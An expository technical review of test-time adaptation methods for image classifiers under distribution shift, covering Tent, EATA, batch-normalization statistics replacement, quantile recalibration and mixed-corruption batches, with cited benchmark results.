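Wang and colleagues updated only the affine parameters because the weights are the only record of the training data that remains at test time. When they updated all the parameters instead, the network never outperformed the unadapted one. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but accuracy then declined. Computing gradients also makes Tent slower. When Hwang and colleagues processed ImageNet-C one image at a time, Tent took a little over twice as long as the unadapted network.

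### Trivial solutions

Entropy minimization on a single image has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class already ranked first. This reduces the entropy to zero without changing the predicted class or teaching the network anything about the corruption. Wang and colleagues guard against this by averaging the entropy over a batch. Each scale and shift parameter applies to every image in the batch, so a change that lowers the entropy of one prediction also has to work for the others.

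This makes the shortcut harder but doesn't rule it out. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a network can reduce the entropy of a whole batch without learning anything useful. It can enlarge all its logits, which makes every prediction more confident without changing the predicted class. It can also assign every image to the same class with full confidence, which gives zero entropy for a batch of any size. When they ran Tent on snowy ImageNet images with a group-normalized ResNet-50, the logits grew rapidly and the predictions shifted increasingly toward one dominant pattern.

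Whether entropy minimization collapses predictions onto one class seems to depend on the predictions before adaptation. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, counted how often a group-normalized ResNet-50 predicted each ImageNet class. Under the heaviest fog, it classified 25.5% of images as geysers, although the true share was 0.2%. After entropy minimization, it classified 99.3% of images as geysers. Under moderate Gaussian noise, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes both before and after adaptation. Nielen and colleagues explain that a corruption can push images of several classes into the region that the network assigns to one class. Entropy minimization then treats these images as one group and pulls them closer together.

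Whether Tent fails on fog depends on the network. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested a ResNet-50 with BN on fog of the same severity. New BN statistics cut its error from 75.6% to 51.5%, and Tent cut it further to 42.5%. A likely reason Tent helped here is that the new statistics had removed much of the shift before entropy minimization could amplify it, though the networks differ in other ways too.

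With batches of one image, the safeguard largely disappears. Niu and colleagues found that applying Tent to one image at a time reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy under heavy Gaussian noise from 2.2% to 0.1%. Computing the update over a sliding window of 32 recent images raised it to 28.1%. Part of that failure comes from estimating the statistics on a single image, but Hwang and colleagues kept the source statistics and still found a loss. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reports 46.7% accuracy for Tent with one image at a time on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, compared with 56.5% for the same pretrained network without adaptation.

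### The separate contributions of statistics and entropy

Most of Tent's improvement on CIFAR-10-C comes from the new statistics. Wang and colleagues report these error rates:

| Benchmark | Unadapted | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, highest severity | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| ImageNet-C, all severities | – | 49.9% | 44.0% |

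On CIFAR-10-C, the new statistics account for 23.5 points of the 26.5-point reduction in error, and entropy minimization adds 3.0. Entropy minimization adds 5.3 points on CIFAR-100-C and 5.9 on ImageNet-C. The CIFAR scores come from offline adaptation and the ImageNet-C scores from online adaptation; offline adaptation lowered the ImageNet-C error to 42.3%. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports a similar division for online adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, where the error at the highest severity was 43.5% without adaptation, 20.4% with new statistics, and 18.6% with Tent.

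Entropy minimization needs many batches to improve on new normalization statistics alone. Niu and colleagues compared a version of Tent that keeps its updates throughout one corruption with one that resets the parameters after every batch. Averaged over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the error was 57.4% when updates accumulated, 69.4% with resets, and 66.5% with new statistics alone. A single step on one batch therefore didn't help, even though the reset version classified each batch again after updating. Tent thus needs earlier batches to resemble the current one, in addition to a shared corruption within each batch, and the benchmark supplies thousands of images with the same corruption in a row.

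Wang and colleagues also found that new statistics moved the internal features of noisy images back toward those of clean images. Tent moved them further from the clean features, but closer to those of a network that had adapted to the noisy images using their true labels.

Why minimizing entropy has this effect is less clear. The original intuition was that confident predictions are mostly right and so can serve as labels. To test it, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, removed every image that the network initially classified correctly (45% of the set) and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images with the same Gaussian noise still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when Tent used all the images. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, the gain was 7.9 points. Correct predictions therefore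 help but are not essential. Press and colleagues found that entropy minimization draws the images into tighter clusters. Accuracy improves while these clusters stay near the features of the training images and declines if long adaptation moves them away.

### Shifts that Tent does not correct

Wang and colleagues also tested digit classifiers on datasets they weren't trained on. A network trained on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, misclassified 18.2% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. Re-estimating the normalization statistics on the test data lowered this error to 15.7%, and one pass of Tent lowered it to 10.0%. But when a network trained on MNIST was tested on SVHN, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

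High initial error alone does not explain this failure. Niu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that started at 97.8% error under the heaviest Gaussian noise, and Tent reduced the error to 71.6%. But that network had learned to recognize objects in varied photographs, and the noise had shifted its features. A network that has seen only plain handwritten digits may have no suitable features for colored numerals on cluttered walls, and rescaling its channels cannot create them. Methods that also trained on the labeled MNIST images did much better, with errors as low as 38.7%.

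Tent also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets that other researchers made by repeating the original collection procedures. Networks make more errors on these sets than on the original ones, so some shift exists, but nobody had applied a common distortion to the images.

### EATA: filtering the images

Niu and colleagues suspected that Tent learns from the wrong images. They sorted noisy ImageNet pictures by entropy, adapted a network to different portions of them and found that including the most uncertain ones lowered accuracy. Their method, EATA (Efficient Anti-forgetting Test-time Adaptation), still classifies every image but gives each one a weight in the entropy update:

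$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{\,E_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < E_0 \text{ and } \cos\bigl(p(x), m\bigr) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The entropy limit $E_0$ is 40% of the maximum entropy. With three classes this is 0.44, so image A in the earlier example passes with a weight of 1.05, and image B gets a weight of zero. The vector $m$ is a running average of the predictions that EATA has already used. EATA skips an image if its prediction is too similar to $m$, because the image would probably produce much the same gradient as earlier ones.

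EATA also penalizes moving affine parameters away from their original values, to preserve accuracy on clean images, which falls when Tent adapts a model to corrupted ones. The penalty is larger for parameters that matter more on clean images. EATA estimates this importance once, in advance, from about 2,000 unlabeled images that resemble the training data.

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, EATA lowered the average error from Tent's 57.4% to 52.2% and used only about half the images for its updates. Under Gaussian noise, filtering out uncertain images reduced the error from 71.6% to 65.7%, which was almost all of the improvement. Filtering out similar images as well reduced it to 65.0% and mainly saved computation. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, EATA's error was only slightly lower than Tent's (19.7% versus 20.2%).

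These results are hard to reconcile with those of Press and colleagues, who also removed images by entropy and concluded that the entropy of individual images may matter less than others had thought. Severity may explain part of the difference. Press and colleagues used noise of severity 3, where filtering out uncertain images improved Niu and colleagues' result by only 2.3 points, compared with 5.9 at severity 5.

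### Results for 75 separate conditions

In August 2026, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reported results for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. The researchers used one pretrained WideResNet-28-10 and gave it 10,000 images per combination, in batches of 200. Every method started each combination with a fresh copy of the network.

New statistics raised accuracy by 12.17 percentage points on average, Tent by 13.29 and the study's version of EATA by 12.25. The improvement grew with severity. Tent gained 3.97 points at severity 1 and 24.93 at severity 5, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4%. The error rates at severity 5 match those in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* to a tenth of a point. Gains also varied widely by type of corruption:

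| Category | Gain from new statistics | Gain from Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.94 points | 27.95 points |
| Blur | 14.40 points | 15.42 points |
| Digital | 7.26 points | 8.37 points |
| Weather | 4.55 points | 5.10 points |

Tent has a small but consistent advantage over EATA on this network. Its average lead was 1.04 points and the average absolute difference was 1.08, so Tent must have been ahead in nearly every condition where the two methods differed noticeably. The researchers do not consider the ranking of the three methods settled, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (9.40 to 15.10 points for new statistics and 10.28 to 16.29 for Tent). But the intervals are wide mainly because the gains differ so much between conditions, and all the methods were tested under the same conditions.

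New statistics lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions and Tent in six. Both reduced accuracy on brightness at severities 1 to 3 and on the mildest fog, contrast and defocus blur; new statistics also reduced it on fog at severity 2. The unadapted network already classified at least 90% of these images correctly, which fits the pattern that Benz and colleagues had found. The losses were small, such as 1.14 points for Tent and 0.79 for new statistics on the mildest brightness change. In contrast, accuracy under the strongest impulse noise rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with new statistics and to 67.0% with Tent.

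The researchers then varied the batch size on six of the corruptions, at severities 3 and 5:

| Batch size | Unadapted | New statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68.51% | 82.27% | 83.82% |
| 128 | 68.51% | 83.35% | 85.06% |
| 512 | 68.51% | 83.62% | 84.77% |

Accuracy with new statistics rose with batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent's accuracy did so in only five and peaked at a batch size of 128 in the other seven. Larger batches give better statistics but leave fewer updates. With 10,000 images, Tent can take more than 300 steps at a batch size of 32 but only about 20 at 512. This trade-off could explain the peak, but the study did not vary the number of steps separately.

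Another test ran for 256 batches without a reset. The corruption changed every 32 batches, and Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice. No method collapsed. Between the first and second occurrences, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on Gaussian noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur. New statistics, which carry nothing over from batch to batch, scored exactly the same both times. This suggests that the stream repeated the same images, in which case Tent's improvement may come partly from having adapted to them before. The stream was also short, and other researchers have seen Tent collapse in longer tests without resets.

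The study's results are weak evidence of how well EATA works. Its version of EATA differed from new statistics alone by only 0.09 points on average, which the researchers attribute to the filtering of unreliable images. The settings suggest a more specific cause. The researchers used a similarity limit $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and a penalty weight of 2,000, which Niu and colleagues chose for ImageNet; for CIFAR-10, Niu and colleagues chose 0.4 and 1. If the running average $m$ is spread evenly over $C$ classes, the cosine similarity between it and any prediction is at least $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is 0.03 for 1,000 classes but 0.32 for ten. On CIFAR-10-C, a limit of 0.05 therefore rejects almost every image once the running average exists, so the network hardly updates.

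These results come from one architecture and one set of small images. Because the main comparison used a fresh copy of the model for each condition, it cannot show whether adapting to noise harms later predictions on fog. In every test, including the continuous stream, each batch contained only one corruption at one severity.

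## Why a corruption shared by the whole batch can be undone

Test-batch normalization replaces one mean and one variance in each channel, and it applies the same two numbers to every image and every position. It can therefore completely undo a corruption only if the corruption shifts and scales all the values in a channel by the same amounts. Burns and Steinhardt described this case and also built examples that depart from it, in which adaptation makes a network less accurate.

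### When the cancellation is exact

Suppose a corruption turns each activation $x$ in a channel into $ax+b$, where $a$ is positive, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for all images and positions. If the clean activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrupted ones have mean $a\mu+b$ and standard deviation $a\sigma$. Normalizing with the new statistics gives

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

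This is exactly the value that the clean image would have produced, apart from the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$ in the layer, so all later layers also receive clean values. Computing it doesn't require knowing $a$, $b$ or which corruption was applied.

Take three images with one activation each, and a corruption that halves every activation and adds 3:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
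|---|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Corrupted activation | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Clean, normalized with source statistics | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Corrupted, normalized with source statistics | 0 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Corrupted, normalized with new statistics | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

A simple change to the pixels can have this effect. A convolution computes weighted sums of pixels, so if every pixel $p_i$ becomes $ap_i+b$, a filter with weights $w_i$ returns

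$$\sum_i w_i(ap_i+b) = a\sum_i w_i p_i + b\sum_i w_i$$

Every channel of the first layer then has the same $a$ and its own constant shift. A uniform change of brightness or contrast nearly has this effect, except where pixels reach the limit of their range and at the edges of the picture, where filters overlap blank padding.

Normalization can undo the corruption only if the factor $a$ is positive. A photographic negative, in which people can still recognize most objects, turns $p$ into $1-p$, so $a=-1$ for every image and position. A standard deviation is never negative, so dividing by it keeps the minus sign, and normalization returns $-(x-\mu)/\sigma$. A filter for dark-to-light edges now responds to light-to-dark edges, and new statistics cannot reverse this.

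The exact result depends on four premises:

- Every image in the batch undergoes the same change.
- The change is the same at every position in the image.
- It affects only the mean and the scale of each channel.
- The image still contains the details that the network uses to recognize the object.

### Changes that affect only part of the image

Burns and Steinhardt use a channel with only two positions to illustrate why the change must be uniform. The two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, are equally common. The value $x_1$ at the first position is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 2 for one class and 6 for the other. The value $x_2$ at the second position is centered on 4 for both classes, so it carries no information about the class. A classifier that checks whether $x_1$ is above 4 is right about 97.7% of the time.

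Now a corruption sets $x_2$ to 0 in every image. The classifier ignores $x_2$, so with the source statistics its accuracy stays the same. But the mean over both positions has fallen from 4 to 2, and adaptation restores the old mean by changing both values. On the original scale, $x_1$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_1 = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\,(x_1-2)+4$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations before and after the corruption. The class that was centered on 2 is now centered on 4, exactly on the decision boundary, so the classifier gets half of its images wrong. Overall accuracy drops to about 75%. Burns and Steinhardt use a simplified formula for the standard deviations, but this makes no difference to the result, because $x_1-2$ is zero at the center of that class.

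They then tested real images, blackening a border a quarter as wide as the picture on every side, so that only 25% of the area remained. Replacing the source statistics with new ones lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures taken from ImageNet.

All the images had the same border, so each batch had a single corruption in the usual sense. A shared corruption is therefore not enough for adaptation to help. Burns and Steinhardt looked at the activations in the first and twenty-first BN layers and found that the values at the center of the image were more suitable before adaptation than after. In one first-layer channel, for example, the border was darker than normal, and correcting the mean for this also changed the center, which contained the object.

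This qualifies an example from Schneider and colleagues, who suggest that a network could adapt to lasting dirt on the camera of a factory inspection system. A thin film of dust over the whole lens would suit the method, but a few large specks would act more like a border.

### Changes that differ between images

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) notes that earlier adaptation methods may depend on conditions that include a shared type of shift, the use of batches and a uniform mix of classes. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions of ImageNet-C, so that foggy images could be mixed with noisy ones, they found almost no benefit from adaptation. New statistics can also do harm when the images themselves are unaltered and only the proportions of different kinds of image have changed, either between classes or within one class.

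For the latter case, Burns and Steinhardt consider a single class whose activations form two equally large groups, one centered on −9 and the other on −1, each with variance 1. The classifier assigns an activation to this class if it is below 0. The class as a whole has mean −5 and variance 17. Suppose the first group grows to three quarters of the class. The mean is then −7 and the variance 13, and restoring the old values gives

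$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{\tfrac{17}{13}}\,(x+7)-5$$

This moves the smaller group across the decision boundary:

| | Center of larger group | Center of smaller group | Errors on this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proportions, source statistics | −9 | −1 | 4% |
| New proportions, new statistics | −7.3 | 1.9 | 24% |

The new proportions made the class easier to classify. Before the change, the classifier got about 8% of its examples wrong because more of their activations lay close to the boundary.

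Training augmentation creates a similar mismatch. Burns and Steinhardt trained their CIFAR-10 network with the usual augmentation, which pads pictures with a black margin and then crops them randomly, so many training pictures had a black strip along one side. In one first-layer filter, these strips produced a separate peak in the distribution of activations. Test pictures have no such strips, so the peak disappeared and the mean fell. Adaptation compensated by raising all the activations, even though those from the picture itself had needed no correction.

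Their remedy was to augment the test images while computing the statistics and then to classify the unaugmented images. The results for all their test sets, in percent accuracy, are:

| Test set | Source statistics | New statistics | New statistics from augmented images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
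| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

On clean images, augmentation recovered almost all the accuracy lost to adaptation. This suggests another reason for the small losses that *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. If that network also trained on padded crops, new statistics would lower its accuracy slightly even on clean images, and adapting to a mild corruption would gain too little to offset that loss.

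Augmentation does not always help, and it made results on ImageNet-C 3.6 points worse. Burns and Steinhardt do not explain this loss. ImageNet networks usually train on random crops enlarged to a standard size. Enlarging a noisy image smooths the noise, so statistics computed from these crops may no longer match the images to be classified.

One sentence in their paper gives 63.2% as AdaBN's accuracy on ImageNetV2, but their results table shows that this is the unadapted network's accuracy. Compared with that network, adaptation therefore raises accuracy by 0.6 points with augmentation and lowers it by 2.3 points without augmentation.

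### Changes beyond the mean and scale

Few real corruptions have a purely affine effect, which would multiply each activation by a constant and add another. Noise adds a different random amount to every pixel. Suppose a filter's clean responses have variance 1 and the noise adds an independent variance of 3. The total variance is 4, so if the layer normalizes with the source statistics, its outputs are spread twice as widely as in training. Using new statistics halves that spread, returning it to normal, but the noise still has three times the variance of the signal. Adaptation prevents the noise from changing the scale of later layers but does not remove it. This fits the finding by Benz and colleagues that an adapted network remained far behind one trained on noisy images.

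Burns and Steinhardt also prove a bound for changes that are only approximately affine. Suppose $x$ becomes $ax+b+e$, where the leftover $e$ has mean zero, is uncorrelated with $x$ and never exceeds $r$ in size. For a channel with clean mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the corrected activation $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{x}-x| \le 2|x|\,\delta+\frac{r}{a}(1+2\delta), \qquad \delta=\frac{r}{a\sigma}<1$$

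The leftover matters more when $a$ is small, because rescaling a flattened signal to its normal range also enlarges the leftover. With $\sigma=1$, $r=0.05$ and $x=1$, the bound is about 0.16 if $a=1$ but 0.68 if $a=0.25$. The theorem covers a single channel, but in a network the remaining error also passes into the next layer.

Results for individual corruptions give a rough test of the idea. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 3:

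| Corruption | Source statistics | New statistics | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.2% | 64.4% | 18.2 |
| Contrast | 46.0% | 64.1% | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.6% | 45.5% | 17.9 |
| Fog | 46.6% | 62.2% | 15.6 |
| Motion blur | 37.7% | 50.2% | 12.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 41.6% | 42.3% | 0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 38.0% | 37.2% | −0.8 |

Contrast reduction is nearly affine, and adaptation helps a lot with it, as expected. But adaptation helps about as much with noise and pixelation, so changes in means and variances can account for many of the errors even when a corruption is not affine. The gain on fog is nearly 16 points even though each ImageNet-C image has its own fog cloud, presumably because all the clouds brighten the picture and reduce its contrast.

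New statistics barely help with Gaussian and defocus blur, even though both are applied in the same way to every image and position. These blurs erase fine detail in all directions, and rescaling a channel cannot bring it back. Motion blur smears the picture along one direction and leaves more detail across it, which may be why adaptation helps more there. Consistent with this, Schneider and colleagues found that adapting a ResNet-50 removed 14% of the errors on blurred images across all severities of ImageNet-C, compared with 19% for weather, 20% for noise and 24% for digital corruptions.

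Adaptation also leaves some of the corruption's effect uncorrected in the images that do benefit. Schneider and colleagues found that the further a corruption moved the network's means and variances, the more errors the network made, even after adaptation replaced those statistics. Nado and colleagues examined the activations of a ResNet-20 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. New statistics brought the activations back into the range seen on training images, but the covariances between features near the end of the network still differed from those in training. BN adjusts each channel separately, so it cannot directly restore the relations between channels.

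### The style explanation

Burns and Steinhardt explain why so many corruptions mainly shift and rescale activations by starting from the idea that each filter detects a pattern. If a corruption makes the pattern more common in all images, the filter's mean response rises. Suppose a network has learned that green pictures often show frogs, and every picture then acquires a green tint. A somewhat green picture is no longer evidence of a frog, but a very green one still is. Subtracting the filter's new mean response corrects for the tint.

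The variance matters when a corruption makes a pattern fainter. A filter for sharp edges responds weakly to slightly blurred ones, so its outputs cluster near zero. Dividing by the batch's smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal.

Burns and Steinhardt conclude that adaptation mostly corrects changes in style and local image statistics, such as texture, color and the sharpness of edges. They draw on a 2019 argument by Geirhos and colleagues that ImageNet networks rely too much on texture. If so, most channels would represent texture, and adaptation could correct little else. They also draw on work by other researchers showing that matching the BN statistics of two pictures can transfer the style of one to the other. On this view, AdaBN gives a set of corrupted photographs the style of the training set.

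The claim about texture now looks doubtful. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting texture and shape in conflict. They smoothed away texture while keeping strong edges, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture and 83% with a shuffled 3 by 3 grid, which breaks up the overall outline. It kept only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts of the object.

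By the researchers' measures, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only 18% of the shape information, so the comparison may overstate how little the network depends on texture. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a network that recognizes objects mainly by texture. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim about local image statistics, because the edges and small parts that the network relied on are also local.

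### Accuracy under natural and artistic shifts

If the style explanation is right, adaptation should help with artistic renderings and do little for photographs that differ in what they show. The three papers from 2020 and 2021 tested five datasets besides ImageNet-C:

- Stylized ImageNet replaces the textures and colors of ImageNet photographs with those of other pictures.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
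- ObjectNet contains photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.
- ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by nearly the same procedure as the original.

All the results below come from ResNet-50 networks, except that Nado and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet-A:

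| Test set | Study | Accuracy, source statistics | Accuracy, new statistics | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Burns and Steinhardt | 38.1% | 46.9% | −14% |
| ImageNet-R | Schneider and colleagues | 36.2% | 40.1% | −6% |
| Stylized ImageNet | Burns and Steinhardt | 7.1% | 10.2% | −3% |
| ObjectNet | Schneider and colleagues | 21.8% | 24.0% | −3% |
| ImageNet-A | Nado and colleagues | 1.80% | 1.87% | −0.1% |
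| ImageNetV2 | Burns and Steinhardt | 63.2% | 60.9% | +6% |
| ImageNetV2 | Nado and colleagues | 62.02% | 58.32% | +10% |

Burns and Steinhardt support their explanation with relative gains in accuracy of 23% on ImageNet-C and 43% on Stylized ImageNet. But the second figure is large mainly because the network's accuracy started at 7.1%. Adaptation removed only about 3% of the network's errors on Stylized ImageNet, roughly the same share as on ObjectNet, which is supposed to be the wrong kind of shift for adaptation.

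Adaptation therefore seems to help with a change of style only if the images share it. Stylized ImageNet alters pictures in many different ways, so a batch has no single style that one mean and one variance per channel could correct, whereas each copy of ImageNet-C has one kind of damage. The pictures in ImageNet-R also vary, but many drawings and cartoons lack the shading and fine texture of photographs, which may give them enough in common for adaptation to gain four points. Schneider and colleagues also tested adaptation on networks that other researchers had trained to be more robust, and all of them improved on ImageNet-R, by 1.8 to 5.3 points.

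They explain the weak result on ObjectNet in a similar way, saying that its images differ from ImageNet's, but not systematically. Networks with group normalization or Fixup, which use no batch statistics, reached 29.2% and 28.5% on ObjectNet, well above the adapted BN network's 24.0%. On ImageNet-R, the adapted network did better than both.

Adaptation has little to correct on ImageNetV2. Schneider and colleagues got no improvement from it at any batch size, and it did less damage as the batches grew, as on the original ImageNet images. They cite an analysis by Engstrom and colleagues that attributes most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to statistical bias in how its makers selected the images. If so, even knowing the new means and variances exactly would not recover the lost accuracy.

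On ImageNet-A, the gain of 0.07 points means that about five more of the 7,500 images are classified correctly. Schneider and colleagues suspect that the main problem on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet is the features the network has learned, whereas corrupted images still contain the features it relies on. This would explain why replacing a network's normalization statistics can help it recognize a dog in fog, but not a dog that it confuses with the background.

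### Why covariate shift does not guarantee success

Covariate shift requires only that the correct labels stay the same. The activations can change in any way, yet papers on test-batch normalization often present the method as a correction for covariate shift.

Matching a feature's overall distribution does not ensure that each class gets its original feature values back. Suppose a feature is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, which are equally common. A corruption changes the pictures so that the feature becomes +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but people can still tell the animals apart, so the correct labels stay the same. The feature's mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1, as in the source data, yet the classifier gets every picture wrong.

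Burns and Steinhardt point out that their examples are compatible with covariate shift, even with no change in class proportions. In the two-position example, the corruption erases a value that did not depend on the class. They also cite a proof that covariate shift is insufficient even if the training and test images have similar distributions, or if some available classifier does well on both.

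Researchers often justify aligning features with a bound on test error. For a classifier $h$ it reads

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h)+\lambda+\bigl|\epsilon_T(h,h^*)-\epsilon_S(h,h^*)\bigr|$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates on training-like and test images, $h^*$ is the classifier with the lowest combined error on both, and $\lambda$ is that combined error. The terms $\epsilon_S(h,h^*)$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h^*)$ measure how often $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. A very flexible network might bring $\lambda$ down to zero. But then $h^*$ is always right, so disagreeing with it is the same as making an error, and the bound becomes

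$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h)+\bigl|\epsilon_T(h)-\epsilon_S(h)\bigr|$$

This is true of any two numbers and so promises nothing about adaptation.

Schneider and colleagues state more narrowly that normalization can remove a covariate shift that changes only the means and variances of the activations. The cat and dog example shows that this condition is still too loose, because it describes the activations only as a group. The corruption can be undone exactly only if every activation changes by the same affine rule.

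### Quantile recalibration

Mehrbod and colleagues relax the requirement that only the mean and scale change. Their method, adaptive quantile recalibration (AQR), matches the whole distribution of each channel. Before deployment, it runs 10,000 training images through the network and stores 101 percentiles of each channel's values, from the lowest to the highest. For each test batch it computes the same percentiles and moves every value to the corresponding place in the stored distribution:

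$$\mathrm{AQR}(x)=p_j^S+\frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\left(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\right)$$

Here $x$ lies between the test percentiles $p_j^T$ and $p_{j+1}^T$, and $p_j^S$ and $p_{j+1}^S$ are the corresponding stored percentiles. Suppose the 80th and 81st percentiles are 3.0 and 3.2 in the test batch and 1.0 and 1.5 in the stored distribution. A value of 3.1 is halfway between the two test percentiles, so it becomes 1.25, which is halfway between the two stored ones.

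With unlimited data, matching percentiles reverses any change that keeps a channel's values in the same order. If a corruption turns activations of 1, 2 and 3 into 1, 4 and 9, matching percentiles recovers the originals, while matching only the mean and variance leaves the middle value too low. Mehrbod and colleagues prove the general result for a network with one hidden layer.

In practice the extra gain is small. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with batches of 512 images, the accuracies were:

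| Severity | Source statistics | New means and variances | AQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 32.9% | 34.2% |

At severities 3 and 5, new means and variances alone provided about 90% of AQR's gain. Quantiles helped most with shot noise (4.2 points more than means and variances at severity 3), frost (3.9) and snow (3.5). They lowered accuracy by a further two to three points on defocus and Gaussian blur. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C, AQR was slightly worse than new means and variances for batches of 128 and about equal for batches of 512.

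Percentiles are also harder to estimate than a mean, especially at the extremes, because a small batch rarely contains a channel's highest and lowest values. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore replace the stored extremes with averages from 1,000 small samples of training data. At severity 5 with batches of 128, this raised accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%. Using means and variances instead gave 32.5%, so AQR needed the correction to outperform this simpler method.

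AQR also works in networks that have no batch statistics to replace. At severity 3, it raised the average accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 58.1% and that of a pretrained vision transformer from 60.0% to 63.8%. The ResNet's results varied widely by corruption, with accuracy rising by 16 points on zoom blur but falling by almost four on Gaussian noise.

The proof still assumes that the same rule changes every value in a channel. In the two-group example from Burns and Steinhardt, where only the proportions changed, perfect quantile matching would restore the old distribution and its error rate of about 8%. That is much better than the 24% from matching the mean and variance, but twice the 4% that the classifier achieves without adaptation.

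## Batches that mix several corruptions

A server that classifies photographs from many phones may receive blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in the same batch. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of users who upload images at different compression rates because their devices and network connections differ. Recomputing the normalization statistics can undo a corruption exactly only if all the images in the batch share it. In a mixed batch, the layer normalizes every image with the same mean and variance per channel, even though the images need different corrections.

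### A mixed batch in one channel

In a channel with source mean 0 and variance 1, corruption might add 2 to the activations of half the images in a large batch and subtract 2 from those of the other half. The batch mean is then 0 and the variance is 5, of which 1 comes from the images themselves and 4 from the shifts. Subtracting a mean of 0 re-centers neither half. Dividing by √5 shrinks the differences between images with the same corruption to 45% of their normal size, and the network needs those differences to tell objects apart.

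If the two halves of the batch are shifted by +1 and +3 instead, the batch mean is 2 and the variance is 2. Subtracting the mean removes the shared shift of +2 but leaves an offset of −1 in one half and +1 in the other. Each offset equals one standard deviation of the activations within a half.

In general, let $d_i$ be the shift of image $i$, $\bar d$ the average shift in the batch, $v$ the variance of the shifts, and $\sigma_s^2$ the source variance. If the shifts are unrelated to what the images show, normalization with new statistics leaves image $i$ with an offset of

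$$\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+v}}$$

| Shifts in the batch | Batch mean | Batch variance | Remaining offsets | Standard deviation within each half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 for all images | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 and +3 | 2 | 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | 0.71 |
| −2 and +2 | 0 | 5 | −0.89 and +0.89 | 0.45 |

The offsets in the last row look smaller than the original shifts of 2, but the signal has shrunk by the same factor. Suppose the next step in the network passes on a channel's value only when it is more than 1 after normalization. If the activations are normally distributed, this happens for 16% of clean values. It happens at very different rates under corruption:

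| Shift of the image | Rest of the batch | Source statistics | New statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Same shift | 84% | 16% |
| +1 | Half shifted by +3 | 50% | 1% |
| +3 | Half shifted by +1 | 98% | 34% |
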